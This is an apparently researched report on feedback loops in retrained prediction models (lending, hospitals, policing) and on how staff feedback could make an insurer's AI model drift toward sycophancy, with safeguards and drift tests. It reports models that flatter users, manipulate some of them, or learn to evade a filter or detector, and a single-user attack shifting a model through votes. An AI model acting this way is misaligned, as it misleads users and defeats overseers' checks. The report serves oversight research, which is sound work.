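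The bank's model became less accurate in almost every setting, while the oracle's accuracy stayed about the same. But recall, the share of good borrowers that the model approves, rose clearly, and precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, stayed level or improved slightly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates point out that an observer with these two common measures but no oracle would probably conclude that the system was improving and blame the lost accuracy on something else, such as a changing market.

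Recall rose because wrongly rejected applicants stopped entering the data after the first round. Suppose the starting data contain 700 good borrowers and the model would approve 600 of them, a recall of 86%. If later rounds add 2,000 approved borrowers who repaid, recall rises to 2,600 out of 2,700, or 96%, even if the model is no better at recognising good borrowers. An insurer that tested each new assistant on letters that handlers had accepted from earlier versions could see a similar rise in scores.

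Retraining can still be worthwhile, because applicants change. *PDx* (2025) describes a system that regularly updates credit models. By its twelfth production cycle, the system caught 2.2% more defaulters in peer-to-peer lending and 9.2% more bad loans in car finance. But a lender can observe defaults only on loans that were made, so these gains do not show whether the updated models also turned away more people who would have repaid.

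Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found both effects in one simulation. Their model repeatedly selected borrowers and then retrained on them. It improved as its data grew, but its average default rate stayed about 6 percentage points above that of a model trained on every applicant. Testing the model only on accepted borrowers produced a much larger error. The estimated default rate was 1.4%, but the actual rate was 21% when the model selected from a representative sample of new applicants.

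### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders use *reject inference* to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One simple method labels them all as defaulters. Other methods use the existing model to predict their outcomes, or give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants.

Researchers can test these methods properly only if some applicants received loans regardless of their scores. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from the online lender Monedo, which had approved a random sample of applications. They trained models with nine methods and measured the average default rate among the applicants each model would accept. Only four of the nine ranked better overall than ignoring rejected applicants altogether. The results include:

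| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | Average default rate |
|---|---|
| Label them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Label a carefully selected part of them (the researchers' own method) | 22.1% |

The worst method assumes that every rejection was correct. An insurer makes a similar assumption when it uses every rejected draft as an example of a bad letter. The assumption was especially poor at Monedo, which had accepted only 20–40% of applicants. It would do less damage in an office where handlers reject few drafts and usually have good reasons.

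Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders have more to gain from better evaluation. Their evaluation method includes rejected applicants by estimating their probability of default. On the Monedo data, it reduced the typical error in a model's predicted default rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Even rough estimates of this probability worked better than leaving rejected applicants out.

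Statistical corrections depend on assumptions that may be false. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that a common assumption behind reject inference held only under narrow conditions. Another approach relies on a *shadow variable*, a fact that helps to predict repayment but had no separate effect on the lender's decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published credit study and a much larger one, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Bücker argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any available fact that predicts it.

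Other data can sometimes stand in for the missing outcome. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates rejected applicants' risk from how they handled their other credit products and finds, as expected, that they defaulted more often than approved applicants. This method needs records such as the credit card history of a person refused a mortgage, and there is no comparable record for a paragraph that a handler deleted.

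Lenders can avoid these guesses by randomly approving some applicants whom the model would reject. They lose money when these borrowers default, so they may want to limit the practice. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes lending to some applicants below the usual threshold while restricting how far below it the lender goes. It finds that without such trials, a lender can set the threshold too high and approve too few people from minority groups. The insurer could similarly have a specialist reopen a random sample of refused claims, whether or not the policyholder had appealed.

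### Loan officers who re-entered the data

Repayment records are less useful if staff entered false information about the borrower. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered details such as income and debts, which a formula turned into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected every application with a rating worse than a fixed cut-off.

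Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could change the details and request a new rating. They also had a reason to do so. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, but not on whether borrowers repaid. One officer made five attempts at a €4,000 loan in 13 minutes, when the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Monthly income entered | Debts entered | Rating | Result |
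|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4.14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4.15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer declines to proceed |
| 4.15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4.16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan goes ahead |

A change in the bank's rules helped the researchers test whether incentives caused this behaviour. On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications first rated 12 passed under the old cut-off but failed under the new one, and the average number of attempts on them rose from 1.93 to 2.76. The average hardly changed for ratings of 10 or better, which passed under both rules.

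After the change, 10.1% of loans that passed with a rating of exactly 11 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those that took one or two. Before the change, the figures at a rating of 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. If the extra attempts had only corrected typing errors, they shouldn't have predicted default. Away from the cut-off, where officers had little to gain from changing a rating, the difference in defaults was not significant. Defaults were also more common when officers re-entered data quickly or lowered the recorded debts and costs, which were easier to manipulate than income because an officer could leave some out.

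This is strong evidence that staff will change a model's inputs to get the output they are paid for. It extends the yes-men problem to employees who must satisfy a formula rather than a supervisor. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues add that manipulation was widespread and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

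The researchers did not study retraining, but the bank's official systems would have made poor training data. Those systems kept only the last attempt, so they would show the borrower above with debts of €10,000. The researchers found the earlier attempts in one risk-management system, and most officers did not know it stored them. Extra defaults among borrowers with false entries could lead a model retrained on the official records to overestimate the risk of lending to people with €10,000 of debts. Honest customers who owed that amount would then get worse ratings.

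At the insurer, a handler could reword a request or leave out an awkward fact about a leak until the assistant drafted a refusal. If the log kept only the last request, the assistant would appear to have agreed immediately. The next version would then learn to refuse claims that really had no awkward facts, and the log would not include the reasons for the assistant's earlier objections.

Incentives can also affect lending without any false entries. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a bank that switched officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Officers made 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. The revised version, *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (2014, revised 2016), gives a different explanation. It reports that the bank's credit standards had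 not changed, but that the bank relied more on figures and approved many applications it would previously have rejected. Officers had also persuaded existing applicants to borrow more. A model retrained on these loans would learn from a different mix of cases, even if every entry were accurate.

### How a lending rule changes later scores

A lending decision can also change the applicant's credit score. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model in which a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average.

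Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to an applicant's credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises their expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank may need a higher chance. If it earns €1 on each repaid loan and loses €4 on each default, it expects a profit only above 80%. It would therefore reject an applicant with a 75% chance, even though a loan would raise their score by 12.5 points on average. Their score stays the same, and the bank may reject them again next year.

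A rule that aimed only to approve more people from a disadvantaged group could lower that group's credit scores, because lending to an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would lower their score by 25 points on average. Liu and colleagues propose judging lending rules by their effect on later scores. In their analysis, the best rule for a disadvantaged group approves more loans than a profit-maximising bank would, but not loans that would probably harm the borrower.

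The model leaves out some consequences of rejection. Liu and colleagues note that a refusal can slightly lower a real credit score, and that in other settings it could seriously reduce someone's chances of success. They also analyse the effect of a decision rule, not of a repeatedly retrained model. Their result still matters for retraining because it shows that later data can be accurate but still reflect earlier decisions. For example, the applicant with a 75% chance has a poor score next year partly because nobody gave them an opportunity to improve it.

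### When a false alarm becomes true

A wrong prediction in a hospital can help cause the outcome it predicted. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a doctor who trusts it may choose palliative care over treatment, and the patient may then die. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this effect with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor believed it, they changed the recorded outcome from survival to death before retraining the model.

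Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die with ordinary care, and the model raises a false alarm for 20% of the other 900. If doctors always follow it, the next training set contains 280 deaths, and all 180 false alarms look correct. If doctors follow it half the time, the training set contains 190.

In the simulation, the rate of false alarms rose with each update when doctors always trusted the model, but AUC, a standard performance measure, hardly changed. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the rise in false alarms, because the retrained model still ranked patients in about the same order while classifying more and more of them as likely to die.

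A model updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest data and then frozen when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. With the loop, updating on only the newest records was among the worst choices, while keeping the original training data slowed the rise in false alarms. The rise was also slower when doctors were more sceptical, which supports the idea that an office feedback loop is weaker when handlers really check drafts.

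The most effective remedy was to exclude from the retraining data every case in which the model had predicted death. Removing only the model's lowest-confidence predictions worked worse than removing cases at random. An insurer could not easily use the most effective remedy, because its assistant drafts almost every letter and excluding everything the assistant influenced would leave almost nothing to train on.

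Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case. It assumes that a false alarm always leads to death when the doctor believes it, and it involved no real patients. In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), they call updates essential for keeping up with changes in data and policy, but warn that updating can amplify a model's errors. The simulation illustrates how such a loop could work but does not estimate how often it occurs in hospitals.

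### When a good warning erases its own evidence

Retraining can also damage a model because its warnings prevented the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain combination of symptoms develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model learns the pattern and warns doctors, who treat these patients early and prevent three quarters of the cases. In the new records, only 10% of patients with those symptoms develop sepsis. If that is about the average for the ward, a model retrained on the new records will stop giving the warning. Doctors then stop treating these patients early, the rate returns to 40%, and the model learns the pattern again the next time it is retrained.

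The predictions can settle if doctors respond in proportion to the predicted risk. The example then fits Hardt's retraining formula with a stable signal of s = 0.4 and a negative influence of ρ = −0.75. The predictions go from 40% to 10%, 33% and 16%, and settle near 23%, where they match the recorded outcomes exactly. But 23% is the risk for patients who receive some extra treatment because of the warning. A doctor who took it as the risk without that treatment would badly underestimate the danger.

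Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (Medical Xpress, 2023). Retraining could improve a model at first by adapting it to new conditions, but later make it worse by disrupting the relationship between patients' symptoms and outcomes. Performance fell sharply even when doctors used the model fairly little and its warnings had a limited effect.

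The damage can spread to models with a different purpose. A warning that prevents sepsis also prevents some deaths, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains. A hospital that later trained a model to predict death would find fewer deaths among patients with the same symptoms. The records would contain no obvious error, since the patients did survive.

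An office assistant could lose a useful habit in the same way. Suppose it reminds handlers to check a policy's start date, and the reminders prevent most date mistakes. After a year, the log contains few such mistakes, and handlers start deleting the reminder because it seems unnecessary. Retraining on their edits would remove the reminder, and the mistakes might return. This would be value drift if the assistant could still check dates on request but no longer gave them priority.

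### What staff did not check

Medical records also reflect which tests doctors chose to order. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares retraining a model on the same types of data with updating it to include laboratory results. One experiment covered patients who had no laboratory results but whom the model should have flagged. When staff could follow up the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk, the retrained model caught 8.0% of this group and the updated model caught 0.8%. Even when staff could follow up half of all patients, the figures were 55% and 36%.

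Most of the loss came from a variable that recorded whether test results were available. The updated model had learned that untested patients are probably at lower risk, presumably because doctors tend to test people who worry them. That is often true, but relying on it gives the least protection to patients whose doctors missed a problem. Similarly, if an insurer's log showed which letters a team leader had queried, a model could learn that an unqueried letter was probably sound, even though the leader might not have opened it.

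A predictive policing model sends patrols to districts with more recorded crime, the patrols record the crimes they find there, and the model responds to the new records by sending more patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that this process can keep returning police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Adding crimes reported by residents to the data weakens the loop but cannot remove it. Correcting the patrol data before the model uses them can remove it, by giving less weight to crimes found in places where the model was already likely to send police.

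### Outcomes an office may never record

The insurer usually discovers a wrongful refusal only if the policyholder appeals, and the assistant's wording may affect how many policyholders do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 20 of those 100 policyholders appeal and win when the letters include a full appeals section, but only 5 do when the letters cover appeals in a single sentence. An insurer that measured errors by successful appeals would conclude that the single-sentence version was four times as safe, although the same number of refusals were wrong.

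Adding outcome labels could therefore strengthen the drift that began when handlers cut the appeals section. A bank that rejects a borrower knows that the repayment record is missing, but the insurer would have a log of thousands of refusals without an appeal and might easily count them all as correct.

Credit scoring has a further advantage, because most bad loans eventually become visible and cost the lender money. Without default records, Berg and colleagues would have found it much harder to tell manipulation from honest correction, and the officer who changed a customer's debts three times might have looked unusually thorough. Rules also require banks and medical device makers to do some checking of their models.

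A memo or a draft policy may never produce an outcome label. If an assistant advises a claims director to stop inspecting small leaks, the insurer might not be able to tell from several years of claims whether the advice was good, because prices, weather and staff would change too. It also couldn't compare the result with what would have happened under the advice it rejected. For much of this work, the director's approval may be the only label available, whether or not the director was right.

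## Safeguards in collecting feedback and in training

An insurer that wants to keep retraining its assistant can add safeguards to which feedback it collects and how it trains on it. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards on language models, mostly small models with simulated users. Others come from pollution audits and banking, and some are only proposals.

| Safeguard | Cause of drift it mainly targets | Where the support comes from |
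|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Local incentives, agreement | Tests on small language models |
| Independent raters | Agreement | Borrowed from pollution audits and banking |
| No verdict from thanks, silence or unedited acceptance | The model's own past outputs | Tests on small language models |
| A record of each rater's role | Agreement with superiors | Proposal |
| Caps on one team's or manager's weight | Local incentives | Proposal |
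| Outside review of a random sample | All three | Borrowed from audits and credit scoring |
| Anchoring to the original model | All three, by limiting build-up | Tests on language models |
| A fixed share of outside data | The model's own past outputs | Mathematics and image generators |
| A penalty on agreement | Agreement | Mathematics, and a language-model test without retraining |
| A reviewed knowledge base | The model's own past outputs | A commercial system with no published results for this part |

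### Using outcomes instead of approval

Training on outcomes should reduce the influence of both deference and local incentives, because whether a refusal was right does not depend on what the team leader thought of the letter or how many letters the handler cleared that day. Kongsilp's shopping models, for instance, did best when the true outcome determined what they were trained on.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, asked a 3-billion-parameter model 100 true-or-false questions, with and without a user's opinion attached, and counted how often the opinion changed the answer. The opinion changed the answer to 23% of questions before training and 5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 97%.

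Those questions had known answers, but the insurer has to wait for its outcomes. If it learns in July how January's appeals ended, it will have retrained the assistant six times by then. The insurer can still set the January letters aside and train on them once it can label them with the outcomes.

Someone other than the handler should record the outcome. Berg and colleagues found that loan officers whose pay depended on volume re-entered customers' details until the loans passed. A handler could similarly classify a lost appeal as a goodwill payment.

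### Raters who have no stake in the answer

Where no outcome exists and someone has to judge the letter, the insurer can choose a rater who neither wrote the request nor reports to the person who did. This should make raters less likely to reward their own mistakes or try to please a superior. Nobody has yet tested Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled rating, so the best evidence comes from Indian factories.

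In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, 233 of which joined a new system. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the new system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies re-checked a random selection of reports, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

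Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their emissions. The experiment introduced independence, re-checks and a bonus together, so it does not show how much independence would achieve on its own. The auditors also had something physical to measure, whereas a colleague rating a refusal letter must often rely on opinion alone.

Rotating reviewers is a cheaper option. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that routinely moved loan officers to new borrowers. Officers who expected a move reported more accurately and gave more bad news, because admitting a problem hurt their careers less than having a successor expose it. But *Costs of Job Rotation* warns that rotation can reduce effort when nobody can verify the information an officer passes on, since the bank then cannot tell whether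 the officer or the successor is to blame. That may be a problem with refusal letters if handlers don't write down their reasoning.

An AI judge would be cheaper still, and it has no manager, but it may miss the faults that staff are best placed to catch. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback. Among the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision 81% of the time when a small model had written the revisions, but only 55% when a large one had. In real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, though there the method for deciding whether an answer had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checks.

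### Reactions that are not verdicts

When staff accept a letter unedited, say thanks or say nothing, the insurer can treat that as no verdict and leave the letter out of training. This mainly prevents the assistant from being trained on its own wording. In Kongsilp's experiments, a judge that first checked for a clear verdict mistook far fewer polite farewells for praise, but it also left the models with too little to learn from.

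Like training on edited pairs alone, this rule would drop the letters in which a handler accepted a good correction from the assistant. The insurer would recover some of them if it picked one unedited letter in fifty at random and asked a colleague of the handler whether the policy supported the refusal. Twenty handlers who each send forty letters a day produce about 16,000 a month, so each handler would answer at most 16 such questions a month.

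Explicit corrections also need sorting, because some apply only to the case at hand. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether users' complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it accepted only 47.9% of them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal preference. A handler may soften a refusal letter because the policyholder has just lost a husband, but the insurer would not want that wording in every refusal.

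Models may not learn much about hard cases even from sorted reactions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using the content of people's reactions, as well as whether they were positive or negative, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Recording who rated, and limiting their weight

To find out whether staff are teaching the assistant to agree with them, the insurer has to know how each rater is related to the author of the request. Four categories would probably be enough: the author, someone in the author's reporting line, an unrelated colleague and an outsider. In the earlier example, authors chose the agreeing draft 80% of the time and colleagues 35%. These rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.4 and −0.6, so the two groups would train the assistant in opposite directions. About thirty mixed pairs from each group would reveal a difference that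 large.

This record should stay out of the assistant's training text. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can use background notes to tell which users will reward bad answers, and it could use a job title in the training text the same way.

The record also creates a privacy problem, because a code for "leader of the four-person marine team" identifies one person. The insurer could store only the relationship between the two people, restrict who can read it, delete it after a few rounds and keep it out of appraisals. These limits also protect the quality of the data, because handlers who suspect that their manager will read their ratings have another reason to give the ratings the manager wants.

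The insurer could use the same record to cap the influence of any one team or manager. Suppose one team supplies 600 of 1,000 letters and prefers short endings 70% of the time, while four smaller teams supply 100 each and prefer them 40% of the time. Without a cap, 58% of the logged preferences are for short endings. If each team counts for a fifth of the total, that share falls to 46%. This weighting makes the data noisier, since the 1,000 weighted letters are only about as informative as 600 equally weighted ones.

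*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, 2025) shows that a single user with only prompts and up or down votes could change a model's behaviour for everyone, which is why a cap on each person's influence might matter. That deliberate attack demonstrates the danger, but not that a cap would prevent it. A cap would do nothing about a bonus that every team shares. If it applied to handlers but not to managers, a manager with thirty staff could still influence thirty sets of ratings.

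### Reviewing a random sample from outside

A random sample sent to an outside specialist would include the letters nobody questioned. It should also include drafts that handlers rejected and a few alternatives that the assistant generated but never showed anyone. Without these, the insurer could not learn whether handlers were rejecting good letters or the assistant had stopped offering them. The nearest precedents are the random re-checks in Gujarat and the loans that Monedo approved at random.

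In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong, but only five of those policyholders appealed and won when the letters had short endings. If a specialist reopened 100 of the other refusals at random, they would find nine or ten mistakes on average, which implies about 95 among all the other refusals. Chance could easily make the count as low as four or as high as fifteen, so one month's sample gives only a rough estimate. That estimate would still be far closer to the true number of mistakes than the five successful appeals.

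Reopening 100 claims is expensive, and an outside reviewer may know less about the insurer's policies than its own staff. The reviewer's independence also depends on who hires them. If team leaders chose the reviewer, the insurer would have the same problem as the old audit system in Gujarat, where firms chose their own auditors.

### Starting again from the original model

Better data reduce the bias in each round, and anchoring training to the original model stops the remaining bias from accumulating. The insurer can do this by starting every round from the original model, penalising distance from it, or both.

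*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared starting points over four rounds of training. A small language model wrote answers, a much larger reward model rated them in place of humans, and the researchers trained small reward models to imitate the larger model's preferences. They were looking for *overoptimisation*, in which the small reward model's scores keep rising while the larger model's scores fall.

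Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. Starting from a model partway between the previous starting point and the latest model gave steady improvement, but could not correct the runs that had overoptimised most.

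The experiment treated the stand-in rater's preferences as correct, so it shows that restarting limits the damage from an inaccurate reward model but does not test what happens when staff consistently reward the wrong thing. Support for restarting in that case comes from the earlier calculation, in which agreement stopped at 41% instead of rising to 84%. A penalty for moving away from the original model can also help within a single round. The strongest penalty Elcock and colleagues tried halved the average drift.

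Anchoring can also block changes that the insurer wants and that may be valuable. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the user's feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. The models were revising single answers, not being retrained, but the results suggest that users know things the model cannot work out. If an AI judge compared an assistant trained on such feedback with one that was not, it might also miss the benefit, and tight anchoring would then seem to have no downside.

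An organisation can restart from the original model and still use the feedback from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting this way and training the reward model on the preferences from every round so far. An insurer could do the same with its corrections. Both useful and biased corrections would stay in the pool, but their effects would not build up in the model's weights from round to round. Training the reward model takes more computation as the pool grows, and the researchers note that restarting gives up gains that continued training might have brought.

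The insurer can also move the anchor deliberately, for instance by adopting a reviewed version as the new reference once a year. With the same reward gap as before, agreement would then reach 84% after five years instead of five months, and the reviewers would have four chances to stop the rise before then.

Outside data can anchor the training set in a similar way. The mathematical results on curated data depend on the share of outside text, not the amount, so an insurer with 2,000 letters written without the assistant could reach a half share by combining them with only 2,000 of the month's 16,000 logged letters. It would lose whatever it might have learned from the other 14,000. Old letters are the easiest source to obtain, but they go out of date, and if the bonus is older than the assistant, they also reflect the effects of the bonus.

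Outside data must also cover the behaviour at risk. General safety examples barely reduced the harm in Williams and colleagues' therapy conversations, so an insurer worried about how its model explains appeals would need good examples of letters that explain them.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that training with this penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among all models that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the original model does.

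To find the size of the penalty, write m₁ for the average of exp(ηr) over the agreeing answers that the original model would give, and m₀ for the same average over its correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of the agreeing answers multiplies m₁ by exp(−ηλ). The odds therefore stay where they started if

exp(−ηλ) · m₁ = m₀

which gives

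λ = (1/η) · ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier five-round example, every agreeing answer earned the same reward, and every correcting answer earned 1 less. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then exp(η), so

λ = (1/η) · ln(exp(η)) = 1

The penalty equals the reward gap at any optimisation strength. With this penalty, agreement stays at 30% in every round instead of rising to 84%. With a penalty of 0.5, agreement would still reach 60% after five rounds.

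The penalty can differ from the average gap when rewards vary within each group. In the earlier example where a tenth of the correcting letters scored exceptionally well, the average gap is 0.5, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.37 at η = 0.1 and zero at η = 0.5.

The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so the trainer must know which requests contain a mistake. Penalising all agreement would teach the assistant to argue with handlers who are right. The trainer also needs software to detect agreement, which Shapira and colleagues warn is often implicit or takes the form of selective framing. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

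Suppose the detector misses one agreeing letter in five because the letter omits the fact that contradicts the handler's mistake, rather than endorsing the mistake. With λ = 1 and each round starting from the previous round's model, agreement still rises from 30% to 58% in five rounds. By then, the detector misses three quarters of the agreeing letters. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when a filter blocked false booking confirmations and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. An insurer that uses a detector or filter therefore needs people to read some of the letters that pass.

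Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested such a penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, before Shapira and colleagues worked out the theory. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. A language model then commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments. Choosing from more comments made the feedback more sycophantic under the ordinary reward and less sycophantic under the penalised one. The researchers selected among finished answers and did not retrain the language model, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of the penalty over several rounds of training. They also caution that such probes can be brittle.

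Later work has reduced sycophancy through training. In the experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues, fine-tuning on examples whose correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion cut the share of changed answers from 24% to 1%. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier use of this method that helped on one set of questions but not on two others, so the 1% may not hold for kinds of questions the model was not trained on.

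Mytsyk and colleagues also tested a reward that needs no correct answers, which would suit an office without outcome labels. The model answers each question 64 times and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns more if it is more common than predicted, and accurate predictions also earn a reward. This method lowered the share of changed answers to 4%, but used about eighty times as much computing as fine-tuning on examples. On the same questions, it barely changed three of the five models tested. The reward also moves a model towards what it already believes, so it would preserve a mistaken belief about a policy.

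Two of their runs produced a model that gave the same answer to every question. Such a model never yields to pressure, so choosing the version with the least sycophancy can select it. Only its accuracy of about 50% revealed the problem. Similarly, an assistant that refused every claim would seem good at resisting pressure from handlers who wanted to pay.

### Keeping corrections outside the model

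The insurer could also leave the model's weights unchanged and store its staff's corrections in a knowledge base that the assistant consults. *GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) describes a commercial system of this kind that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Its knowledge base holds examples, written instructions and descriptions of the company's data.

An analyst at a holding company asked about "our" sports organisations, and the system returned results for all sports organisations. The analyst complained, and the system suggested changes to two examples and one instruction. A user can accept, alter or reject each suggestion and immediately see the resulting query. Accepted changes then go through tests for new errors, and a person has to approve them. The system logs every change and can return to any earlier version.

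Putting staff preferences in written instructions instead of retraining on them avoids much of the drift. If staff accept an answer without reading it, the assistant does not change, and a correction about leaks does not alter the weights that also produce its advice on theft. If the insurer wants one sentence on appeals instead of four, one person has to write that instruction and another has to approve it, so the change is customisation rather than drift. The insurer can also delete the instruction later, whereas a bias in the weights is hard even to find.

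Maamari and colleagues name two measures of how well the feedback process works, both based on how many suggested changes users accept, but give no figures for either. On part of a public benchmark, their system GenEdit answered 60.6% of questions correctly with its written instructions and 50.0% without them. Another of their systems, which used a fine-tuned model, scored 67.2%, but they deploy GenEdit because the other system could not handle their customers' more complex queries.

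A knowledge base does not remove the pressures on the people who write it. In GenEdit, the user who complains also chooses the changes, so a form of author-coupled rating remains. If a team leader approves the changes, the leader's opinions can become written rules, and many individually reasonable rules may have a combined effect that nobody would have approved. Examples taken from old logs can also reintroduce the assistant's own past wording. The assistant may be more likely to follow a mistaken entry than a mistaken handler, since Kumar and Chopra found that most models followed a "verified source" more readily than a user. The insurer would therefore still need approvers from outside the team and someone to reread the whole collection periodically.

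## Testing, release rules and legal duties

None of these safeguards guarantees that the assistant's values stay the same, so the insurer also has to measure them. General tests can miss a change. OpenAI's required tests did not measure sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Williams and colleagues found that a model that manipulated 2% of its users still did well on public tests. The insurer needs test questions about the particular values at risk and needs to know how large a change those questions could miss.

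### Measuring a change in disposition

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats detecting drift as a calibration problem, like checking a laboratory scale. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests.

The basic unit is a stem, a question designed to reveal one disposition. Another model rewrites each stem in six ways, and Kaplan calls each version a probe. The main experiments used 30 stems on self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task does not need), 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, which were not reworded. A separate language model, the judge, decides whether each reply is aligned. Drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions of the model.

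Kaplan had every version answer every probe twice to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds, even though nothing had changed. If an insurer saw a 3-point fall after retraining, its assistant might therefore not have changed.

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. With 30 stems, the minimum detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that answered less consistently.

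A better judge would hardly improve these figures. The judge caused only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Even if the judge caused 16% and the insurer replaced it with a perfect one, the minimum detectable drift would shrink by only about 8%. Doubling the number of stems would shrink it by 29%, and quadrupling the number would halve it. Rewording old questions helps less, because a model tends to answer all the versions alike. The insurer would learn more from 60 different claim files than from 30 files with twice as many rewordings of each.

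The judge's consistent mistakes mostly cancel out when it scores both versions. However, if it cannot detect when a letter politely discourages an appeal, testing more letters will not reveal that kind of drift. The insurer should keep every reply so it can rescore the old ones if it changes the judge.

Kaplan tested the instrument by fine-tuning models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and switching this off changed the result dramatically:

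| Share of harmful advice in training | Self-interest drift with reasoning on (points) | Self-interest drift with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

An insurer that tested its assistant with reasoning on, then switched reasoning off to save money, could release a change that its tests had not shown. Average scores can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions showed no detectable change, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

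These experiments used two small models and a single round of deliberately harmful training, so they are more useful for learning how to measure drift than for estimating how much drift staff feedback causes. Only the preliminary run included questions about sycophancy, so the insurer would have to write its own, preferably from old claims whose appeals have been decided, because it would then know the right answers.

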